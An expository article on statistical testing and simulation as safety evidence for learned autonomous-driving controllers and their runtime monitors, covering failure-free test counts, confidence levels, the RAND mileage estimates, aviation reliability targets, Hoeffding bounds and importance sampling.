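# Statistical testing and simulation as evidence for the safety of learned controllers and AI monitors

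## What is being tested, and what would count as a guarantee?

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that decides how a machine acts and whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Such controllers drive cars on public roads. Nobody can calculate from the design of such a network how often it will fail, so developers run the system on roads, on closed tracks and in simulators, count the failures, and use statistics to draw conclusions. Much of the statistical reasoning comes from software engineering, where, well before the first robotaxi, people were arguing about what a long run of successful tests proves.

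A car might have a controller that turns camera images into steering and acceleration commands, and a separate monitor that checks what the controller is about to do and can make the car brake instead. Before asking whether this car is safe enough, we need to know what kind of answer is possible.

### A controller without a specification

Most developers used to build such a car as a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual chain: a perception module finds the objects around the car, a prediction module forecasts their movements over the next few seconds, a planning module works out a trajectory, and a control module turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. An engineer can inspect what passes between modules. If the perception module reports an empty road where a pedestrian stands, the fault is in that module. An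 end-to-end controller has no such inspection points, or none with an agreed meaning. Developers train the whole network at once on examples of driving, adjusting everything between the pixels and the steering wheel to improve the final action. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

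The label "end-to-end" is loose. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that many systems called end-to-end keep recognisable internal structure, such as a bird's-eye representation of the scene. They count as end-to-end because developers train those internal parts to improve the final driving plan. The boundary between end-to-end and modular cars has limited importance for a tester, since modular cars usually rely on neural networks for perception and so contain at least one part with the same difficulty.

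Learned models are difficult to guarantee because they have no specification, which is a statement of what a program must do for every input it may receive. A lift's specification might include the rule that the doors stay shut while the cabin moves, and engineers can prove that the code obeys this rule. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) credits such specifications with the very high reliability that conventional systems can reach, and describes the same reliability as unlikely for learned models.

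Neither the car's code nor its training data specifies how the car should drive. The program that runs the network multiplies and adds numbers, and it would be the same program if the network drove badly, because the behaviour depends on millions of learned weights. A data set records what drivers did in the situations that occurred and does not specify what to do in others, although Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan that data is the new specification. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that human drivers may not even behave consistently in unusual situations.

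People can write down part of what the car must do. Sifakis (2023) observes in *Testing System Intelligence* that traffic rules can be stated formally and that a computer can check a recorded drive against them. But those rules refer to vehicles, lanes and pedestrians, while the controller receives pixels, and nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Many proof methods for neural networks therefore try to show only that a slight change to a given image leaves the output the same, though that output may still be wrong. Even this is difficult for large networks. Bensalem and colleagues put the limit of one family of methods at about 10,000 neurons, while the networks that industry uses have several million.

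Sifakis concludes that neural networks can only be validated empirically, using only their inputs and outputs. Such tests can disprove the claim that a car never collides by producing one collision, but they cannot prove it, however many runs are collision-free.

A deterministic guarantee would rule out all failures, but Bensalem and colleagues consider it infeasible in an environment as uncertain as a road. A probabilistic guarantee would be a proven bound on the probability of failure, but they know of no practical method that yields a tight one. They therefore settle for a weaker, statistical guarantee that the failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. It includes a confidence level because the bound is based on a sample.

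### The monitor and the fallback

Even if nobody can guarantee in advance that the controller is safe, a designer can still limit the harm it can do. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) describes a way to do this called a runtime assurance architecture. An untrusted system, here the end-to-end controller, drives the car in normal operation. A trusted monitor checks the controller's output against a set of essential properties, for instance that the car can still stop short of whatever is ahead. When the monitor detects a violation, it triggers a switch that replaces the controller's commands with those of a trusted system, a simpler program that might only brake the car to a halt in its lane. The switch gives control back once the monitor finds that the controller has recovered.

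The alarm has to come early. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so a monitor that correctly recognises a pedestrian at 10 metres has recognised her too late. Sifakis and Harel therefore want designers to study the dynamics of the machine closely enough to anticipate hazards. They also want the trusted parts to rest on explicit models that engineers can validate. If the essential properties are in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold, established techniques can generate the monitor automatically. (The older Simplex architecture is a close relative, and descriptions of it differ. Sifakis and Harel have it shut the system down in a safe state; *GURU* (2026) has it switch to a verified fallback.)

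Companies already use variants of this on the road. NVIDIA supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with an end-to-end stack for the core driving and a parallel classical stack for safety. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) describes a separate, AI-based onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its driving system proposes. An AI-based monitor cannot be called "trusted" by construction, so it has to be tested too.

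Bensalem and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a specification, which forces a monitor to judge behaviour from examples instead of simply comparing it with a rule. The monitor they propose groups earlier inputs by similarity and puts a box around each group. It accepts a new decision that falls into a box of good behaviour and rejects one that falls into a box of bad behaviour. It can accept bad decisions and reject good ones. They note that a monitor that rejected every decision would make the network safe but ruin its performance. How much a realistic monitor helps depends on its coverage, the share of hazardous situations created by the controller that the monitor both detects and prevents from becoming accidents.

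### Failure rates and what they refer to

A failure rate must be stated for particular operating conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the makers built the system. For the example car, these might be dry suburban roads by day, at up to 50 kilometres an hour. The operational profile adds how often each situation occurs, as a probability distribution over the situations the car will meet in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) treats the design domain as an operational profile without the distribution.

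Testers divide driving into scenarios, short sequences of events with particular road users, speeds and weather. The failure probability per scenario, p, is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile. Sorted into n classes of scenario, it is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wᵢ is the share of class i in actual driving and pᵢ the chance of failure within that class. Some invented numbers show how much the weights matter. Say that following another car makes up 90% of scenarios and goes wrong once in a million, that turning across traffic makes up 9% and goes wrong once in 100,000, and that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in the remaining 1%, where the car fails once in 1,000. Then p is about 1.2 in 100,000, and the pedestrian accounts for some 85% of it. In a district where pedestrians step out twice as often, p almost doubles, though the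 software is the same and the car has not left its design domain.

The assessor chooses what counts as a failure. Zhao and colleagues mention crashes, deaths, near misses and occasions when a human takes over, and a bound on one of these is not a bound on another. The assessor also chooses the unit, which changes how a figure looks. Sifakis gives fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as an example of a level that random testing cannot guarantee in practice. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is less than one failure in 2.5 billion miles.

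The unit also determines the statistical model. Scenarios and trips are separate trials that end in success or failure, and the Bernoulli model fits them. In this model, each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, so a given sequence of n trials with k failures has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Miles and hours accumulate continuously, and failures can occur at any point, so the Poisson model fits. If failures occur at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). The two models give nearly the same results when failures are rare. For example, at a failure rate of one in a thousand, the probability of no failures in a thousand trials or miles is 36.8% under either model.

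Both models assume a constant failure rate and independent failures. Neither assumption holds well for real cars, because software updates can change the failure rate and a low sun that blinds the camera at one junction will probably blind it at the next. Counting whole trips instead of single scenarios can reduce the dependence between failures, but it doesn't address the effect of updates.

### What "95% confidence" means

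When the testers report that p is at most p0 with 95% confidence, they mean that this car passed a test that any system with p above p0 would fail at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes the test procedure. They chose the number of trials and the pass mark before testing began to guarantee that failure rate.

The 95% in "at most p0 with 95% confidence" describes what would happen if somebody repeated the testing many times. It is not the probability that the car's p lies below p0. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for a confidence bound of their own, which gives no probability distribution for the actual error. Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 controllers, all slightly worse than p0. Up to about 50 can be expected to pass, and the statement "at most p0 with 95% confidence" will be false for every one of them. If another manufacturer submits only controllers that are better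 than p0, the same statement will be true for every one that passes. The probability that a controller that passed is a good one therefore depends on what there was reason to believe before the test. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief and revises it in light of the results.

The bound is also an average over the operational profile. If a certain scenario makes up one millionth of all driving and the car fails in it every time, this adds only one in a million to p, so the car may still meet a bound of one in 100,000. Because p0 is only an upper limit, the true p may be far lower. A car that misses the pass mark may therefore still be good enough, particularly after a short test. The required test length depends on p0 and the chosen confidence.

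### How testers pick the cases, and where they run them

Car testers choose how to select their test cases and, separately, where to run them. They can draw cases at random from the operational profile, which is statistical testing, or pick cases they expect to be hard, which is scenario-based testing. They can run either kind on a public road, on a test track or in a simulator. People who write about car testing often contrast "mile-based" with "scenario-based" testing, and this contrast is about how cases are selected. Zhao and colleagues define mile-based testing over real or simulated miles, and they list simulators, proving grounds and public roads as places for scenario-based tests.

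| | Real car, on a road or test track | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases drawn at random from the operational profile | The car makes ordinary trips within its design domain. With enough miles, this supports a bound on the real failure rate. | The simulator generates situations at their real frequencies. This supports a bound on the failure rate in the simulator. |
| Cases picked because they are hard | Staff pull a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked van. This shows whether the car copes with that case, and gives no overall rate. | A search program varies speeds and distances until the car crashes. This turns up many candidate failures, and gives no overall rate without reweighting. |

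Researchers still dispute which of these four combinations supports which claim. To support a claim about how often the car will crash in service, testers need either random cases or a way to relate their results to real frequencies. If they know the weights wᵢ, they can concentrate on the dangerous classes and recombine the results with the formula above; importance sampling does something similar for individual cases. Without the weights, they cannot derive a crash rate from the scenarios passed. Zhao and colleagues stress that the remaining risk is still unknown even when a test suite reaches 100% scenario coverage, meaning that it has exercised the whole of some defined space of test situations.

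Sifakis objects to the claim that a driving system is safe because it has covered 10 billion simulated miles, arguing that somebody must first show how those miles relate to real ones. Estimating from simulation how often the system would fail on real roads requires both an accurate simulator and randomly drawn cases, and neither makes up for the lack of the other.

### Debug testing and acceptance testing

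Tests also differ in purpose. Debug testing looks for faults to remove, while acceptance testing assesses the product as it stands so that someone can decide whether to release it. Debug testing usually uses hard cases and acceptance testing uses random ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but Zhao and colleagues show with a small model that random cases are sometimes better for debugging too.

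In their model, a car has a single fault, which causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q. Testers who run t random scenarios miss the fault with probability (1 − q)ᵗ and remove it completely if they find it, so the expected failure probability after testing is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If they instead run t chosen scenarios, each of which exposes the fault with probability d, the expected failure probability is q(1 − d)ᵗ. Chosen scenarios therefore leave a lower expected failure probability only if d is larger than q.

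Whether scenarios that experts picked for their difficulty meet that bar depends on which kind of driving the fault affects. Suppose the experts divide their tests equally among 20 classes of scenario, so that each class gets 5%. A pedestrian manoeuvre that makes up 0.1% of real driving then gets 50 times as many tests as it would under random driving, while ordinary car-following, which makes up 60%, gets only a twelfth as many.

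Faults also differ in how much they matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing only such faults makes a car hardly safer, however many are removed, so the number of repairs is poor evidence for release. Each repair also produces a new version of the controller, and a bound on p for that version has to come from tests of that version, on cases drawn from the operational profile or reweighted to match it.

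## How many tests does a given failure rate require?

Suppose testers want to show that the example car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The simplest test is to draw scenarios at random from the operational profile, run them, and accept the car only if it passes them all. A short calculation gives the number of scenarios needed. Many published figures for how far a self-driving car must drive before release come from this calculation or a similar one.

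### The failure-free rule

A car with failure probability p gets through n independent scenarios without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, so among all the cars that are worse than the claimed bound p0, those that are only just worse have the best chance of passing. The testers have 95% confidence if even these cars pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

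Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0). The numerator is about −3.00, and for small p0 the denominator is about −p0, so n is about 3/p0. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and n is about 4.6/p0. The Poisson model gives the same result for miles, since e^(−λm) falls to 0.05 when m is about 3/λ. For 95% confidence, the test must therefore be long enough that a car exactly at the limit would fail about three times on average, and the car under test must not fail at all.

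| Claimed bound p0 | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

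Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, while making p0 ten times lower makes it ten times longer. If a scenario takes 30 seconds, one car driving without a break needs 104 days to support a bound of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, and about 2,850 years to support one in a billion.

The required number of tests, n, does not depend on the size of the neural network or on how many different situations the car might meet. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021) rely on this in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, where they validate a network that flies a towing kite in simulation. They note that other statistical methods for designing controllers need more runs as the problem gains dimensions. The rule therefore works for a controller that nobody can inspect, provided that the cases are independent and come from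 the operational profile. (A later section covers tests that depend on one another.) However, a pass does not show testers which situations are dangerous.

Choosing between several controllers requires more tests. If testers run ten candidates on the same scenarios and keep one that never failed, there are ten chances for a bad candidate to pass by luck. Karg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. For ten candidates, the required number of tests n rises only from 3/p0 to 5.3/p0, because n grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

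### Allowing for failures

A good car may still fail once in a long test, and under the failure-free rule that single failure sinks the claim. Testers can instead allow up to k failures and run a longer test. They add up the binomial probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures in a car with failure probability p0, and choose n so that the sum is at most 0.05. For small p0 they can use the Poisson model and write μ for n × p0, the number of failures to expect at the limit. With one failure allowed, the condition is

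e^(−μ)(1 + μ) ≤ 0.05

which gives μ = 4.74, so the test needs about 4.74/p0 scenarios. With two failures allowed, the bracket becomes 1 + μ + μ²/2 and the test needs about 6.30/p0. To support a bound of one in 100, testers therefore need 299 scenarios without a failure, 473 with at most one or 628 with at most two.

Testers have to choose k, the number of failures they will allow, before they start. Suppose they plan for no failures, see one, and extend the test to 4.74/p0 trials, hoping to see no more. Under this procedure, a car with a failure probability of exactly p0 passes 7.6% of the time, so the claim of 95% confidence is false.

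### The developer's risk

The calculation so far limits the chance that a bad car passes, but not the chance that a good car fails, which statisticians call the producer's risk and which falls on the developer. With n = 3/p0, a car whose true failure rate is p0/c passes with probability 0.05^(1/c). A car twice as good as claimed therefore passes only 22% of the time, and one ten times as good passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a car must be 58 times as good as claimed.

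Allowing failures improves these odds but requires a longer test. In each row of the table below, a car with a failure probability of exactly p0 passes 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if p is half of p0 | Chance of passing if p is a tenth of p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/p0 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/p0 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5/p0 | 57% | over 99% |
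| 12 | 19.4/p0 | 82% | over 99% |

A developer can also fix both risks first and calculate n from them. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, does this in a report on testing systems that detect obstacles for automatic trains. He supposes that the true failure probability p is around half of p0 and uses the formula

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p0(1 − p0)))² / (p − p0)²

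Here a and b are quantiles of the normal distribution. The tolerated risk of rejecting the good system determines a, and the tolerated risk of accepting one with failure rate p0 determines b. If these risks are 20% and 5%, a is 0.84, b is 1.64, and n is about 20/p0, which agrees well with the last row of the table. If both risks are 5%, n rises to about 32/p0. For a bound of one in 10,000, these two choices require roughly 200,000 and 315,000 tests, compared with 29,956 under the failure-free rule.

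(Readers who compare sources should check which risk an author means by "significance level". Wiesbrock uses it for the risk of rejecting the good system, while the RAND report discussed below uses it for the risk of accepting a bad one.)

The formula's denominator is the squared difference between the true failure rate and the claimed one, so a developer whose car barely meets the claim must run a very large number of scenarios. If the car's true failure rate is a tenth of the claimed rate, p0, the developer can allow a single failure, run 4.74/p0 scenarios and pass 92% of the time. Proving a claim therefore takes far fewer scenarios when the car beats it by a wide margin.

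### Hoeffding's inequality and rare failures

Some authors calculate n from Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial distribution. It applies to the average of any independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. For test results, it limits the chance that the observed failure rate falls short of the true one by a margin t or more:

P(true rate − observed rate ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

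Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3.0/(2t²) tests for 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most t above the observed rate. Suppose a car fails about half of a set of hard scenarios and the testers want an upper bound within five percentage points of the observed rate. The inequality then requires 600 tests, while a calculation that uses the actual spread of the results requires about 270. Many testers would accept the extra tests in exchange for a formula with no further assumptions. Karg and colleagues mention earlier work that validated a learned controller with Hoeffding's inequality, although they use the binomial sum themselves.

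When failures are rare, Hoeffding's inequality requires far more tests than the failure-free rule. The spread of an observed failure rate depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and almost equal to p when p is tiny. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, so it allows for a spread near the maximum. If no failures occur, the margin t has to be as small as p0, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires 1/(2p0) times as many tests as the failure-free rule. That factor is 50 for a bound of one in 100 and 5,000 for one in 10,000. For a bound of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests and the failure-free rule 4.6 × 10⁹. A simulator running a million tests a second would need 73,000 years for the first and 77 minutes for the second.

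Levy and Perl (2026) use these figures in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for regulating AI. A public authority would fix an acceptable failure probability in advance, and the developer would then show by sampling that the system stays below it. Their example is the camera network of an automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. They take the limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour from aviation and write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size for 99% confidence beforehand. They do not give that sample size, which is the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ above.

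Substituting the binomial distribution would not fix the proposal as it stands, because its procedure does not count failures. The developer draws images that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly disturbed copies of each, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for every copy. For each image, the developer fits a normal curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a disturbance pushes this confidence past a threshold. The developer then averages the probabilities over all images to estimate the failure rate and adds a margin calculated from Hoeffding's inequality.

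That margin covers random variation in which images were sampled, but not error in the fitted curves. On a normal curve, a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size has no points, so the estimate depends on the curve still fitting far beyond the data. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of the exact answer on networks small enough for exact counting. In a test with misspelt text, where the values did not follow a normal curve, it gave 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That accuracy is good for failure rates of several percent, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as the failure rate they want to certify.

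The sample excludes pedestrians whom the network overlooks in undisturbed images, so the procedure estimates how robust the network's correct answers are and omits its ordinary mistakes. The result is also a probability per disturbed image. Comparing it with a limit per hour requires knowing how many images the brake processes in an hour and how errors on different images depend on each other.

Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept. They report no measurements from it and leave a full validation to future work. They concede that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and that developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ the problem is worse, because no system could pass, however good it was. With a limit of 1%, the sampling step would need about 23,000 images, which is feasible. Their proposal that an authority should set the limit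 before testing does not depend on the inequality.

### How many miles on American roads?

Kalra and Paddock calculated the test mileage needed for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate includes motorcycles, buses and heavy trucks because Kalra and Paddock had in mind vehicles that can drive wherever a human can. To convert miles into years, they assumed that 100 test cars would drive day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, covering about 22 million miles a year.

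| What the test should show (distances in miles, times for the 100 cars) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million, 12.5 years | 3.9 million, 2 months | 1.6 million, 1 month |
| Rate to within 20%, if it is near the benchmark (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion, 400 years | 125 million, 5.7 years | 51 million, 2.3 years |
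| Rate below the benchmark, if it is in fact 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% chance of success) | 11 billion, 500 years | 161 million, 7.3 years | 65 million, 3 years |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the failure-free rule, 3.00 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Kalra and Paddock present it as a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. The developer's risk applies here too, since cars twice as safe as human drivers would have a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, less than half a percent of what the rule requires.

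Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than bounding it. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of deaths in the data. To get within 20% at 95% confidence, the testers need (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer.

Kalra and Paddock first calculate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, cars that are 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of showing it, so they raise the distance to 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. About 99 people would die during that test. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

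Kalra and Paddock's distances for demonstrating an improvement over human drivers are somewhat low. Their formula uses the statistical spread of the safer cars even when limiting the chance of passing cars no safer than human drivers. Wiesbrock's formula uses a separate spread for each case. With the same inputs, it gives 13.2 billion miles, while theirs gives 11.3 billion. The relative gap is wider for larger improvements. For cars twice as safe as human drivers, Wiesbrock's formula gives 1.8 billion miles and theirs gives 1.1 billion.

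Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as exactly known, though they list reasons why it is not. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and may keep falling during the test. By one estimate, 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes also go unreported. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the test even longer.

A benchmark failure rate can itself be very uncertain. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses the example of New York's 13,437 taxis, which drive some 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015. That is one such crash per 134 million miles. Under the failure-free rule, showing that a vehicle does at least as well takes 401 million miles without such a crash for 95% confidence, and 617 million for 99%. But seven crashes in one year are compatible with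 a long-run average of anything from about three to 14 a year, so the 95% figure could be anywhere from 200 million to a billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show that their cars are safe by test-driving them before release. For deaths, the arithmetic supports this conclusion even on the most favourable assumptions. For crashes, a month of crash-free driving by 100 cars would be enough in principle, but cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have about three crashes in that month. Kalra and Paddock think that testers could compare crash rates statistically, though perhaps only after years of driving. They also mention that the test could be shorter if it only had to show that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers. This helps if the cars are in fact better, because the weaker claim widens the gap between the true rate and the claimed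 one. A later section covers how much real fleets have driven since then.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a far stricter standard. At 25 miles an hour, the American death rate corresponds to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a requirement for civil transport aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, around 270 times lower. They do not consider this excessive, because a system that just met it would still have a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The official requirement excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini object to exempting software where engineers otherwise quantify risk.

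Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test such software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their main example is a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy under test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

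One failure is too few for a sound decision, so Butler and Finelli also design a test to distinguish the system just described from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. This test requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 copies. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic. The testers reject the system only if the third failure comes within 8.18 billion hours of combined running time, so they can stop and accept it once they pass that total with fewer than three failures. That takes about 93 years, which is also impractical.

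Butler and Finelli show that whether testers can run the software faster than real time depends on how often the system receives an input. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure probability per input adds up quickly. If a system received one input an hour and each input took a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 32 years. With one input a day, it would fall to 16 months. A controller that steers a car from a stream of camera images is in the same position as the flight controller, because its testers cannot reduce the rate of its inputs.

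Engineers still need long tests if they predict the failure rate from debugging records, extending the downward trend as they remove faults one by one. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed six faults. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Programmers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them lowers the failure rate less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

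Redundancy can reduce the testing a system needs only if the redundant programs fail independently, and nobody can test for independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system fails only when at least two programs fail on the same input. If each program fails independently once in a million inputs, the system fails about three times in 10¹² inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli also imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, assume independence, and overestimate the reliability of the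 system by a factor of more than 300.

Butler and Finelli see two options, neither of which appeals to them: relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or stop trying to establish the failure rate by experiment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its top safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

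Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which gives a probability for the next failure instead of a confidence level. They model an observer who begins with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then watches a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

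So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of another billion hours, the observer has to watch a billion hours without a failure. The failure-free rule requires 3 billion hours for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The first figure is for a prediction about future operation and the second is for a bound on the failure rate, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with strong beliefs.

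They also considered an observer who does start with such beliefs. This observer wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer has to hold practically the same belief before the test starts. The 1,000 hours add almost nothing, and the case for the program rests on whatever justified the initial belief.

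## How can simulation estimate rare failures with few runs?

On a real road, testers have to wait for failures to occur at their natural rate. In a simulator, they can repeat the example car's encounter with the pedestrian behind the parked van as often as they like, at any speed, without hurting anyone. They can replay a crash exactly, then change one detail and see whether the car still crashes. When the developer changes the software, testers can run the new version in the same few seconds of traffic.

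Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, show what replay can reveal. They ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program from the company Comma AI, in a simulator and traced one crash to a low sun. The sun blinded the camera, and the perception module correctly gave a very uncertain position for the car ahead. The planning module made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. Neither module had failed badly by itself, so separate tests of the two would have missed the fault. (OpenPilot's parts normally exchange messages in no fixed order, so Norden and colleagues had to force them to run in sequence to make the runs repeatable.)

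Testers can also run simulations on many machines at once. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations running up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. For rare failures, though, the greatest advantage of simulation is that testers can run dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur in reality, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this.

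### The cost of plain random simulation

Without that correction, testers draw n scenarios at random from the operational profile, as the simulator represents it, and take the share that fail as their estimate of p. The standard error of this share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

For a relative error of 10%, the expected number of failures, np, has to be 100, so testers need about 100/p runs. Kalra and Paddock wanted nearly the same precision when they asked for 96 deaths. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a learned controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, 100 failures take about 280,000 runs.

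If p is one in a million, the testers need 100 million runs. (The failure-free rule needs only 3 million, but it gives an upper bound on p rather than an estimate.) In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 simulated runs of a self-driving truck on a rented machine that costs $1.20 an hour. At that pace, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million.

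### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability density of scenario x in the simulator's traffic model, and let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in x and 0 otherwise. The testers choose another density g(x) that produces dangerous scenarios more often. Multiplying and dividing by g leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

So they can draw n scenarios from g and count each failure with the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x):

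estimate of p = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

A failure that g produces 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth of a failure. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (E[I(x) w(x)²] − p²)

where E is the average over scenarios drawn from g. If g equals f, all weights are 1 and this is the variance of plain sampling. The ideal g would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, the variance would be zero, and a single run would give the exact answer. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that nobody can construct this g without already knowing p.

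A decent g is often good enough. Suppose a scenario has a single variable x, such as how suddenly the pedestrian steps out, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the car fails when x exceeds 4.75. Then p is about 1.02 in a million, and plain sampling needs about 98 million runs for a relative error of 10%. The testers instead draw x from a normal distribution with mean 4.75, so that about half of the runs fail. The weight works out as

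w(x) = e^(−4.75x + 11.28)

A failure at x = 4.75 counts for 1/79,000 of a failure, and one at 5.75 counts for about 1/9,000,000. The average of I(x)w(x)² is e^(4.75²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9.5, which comes to 6.4p². The relative variance is therefore 5.4/n, so the testers need about 540 runs, while plain sampling would need 180,000 times as many.

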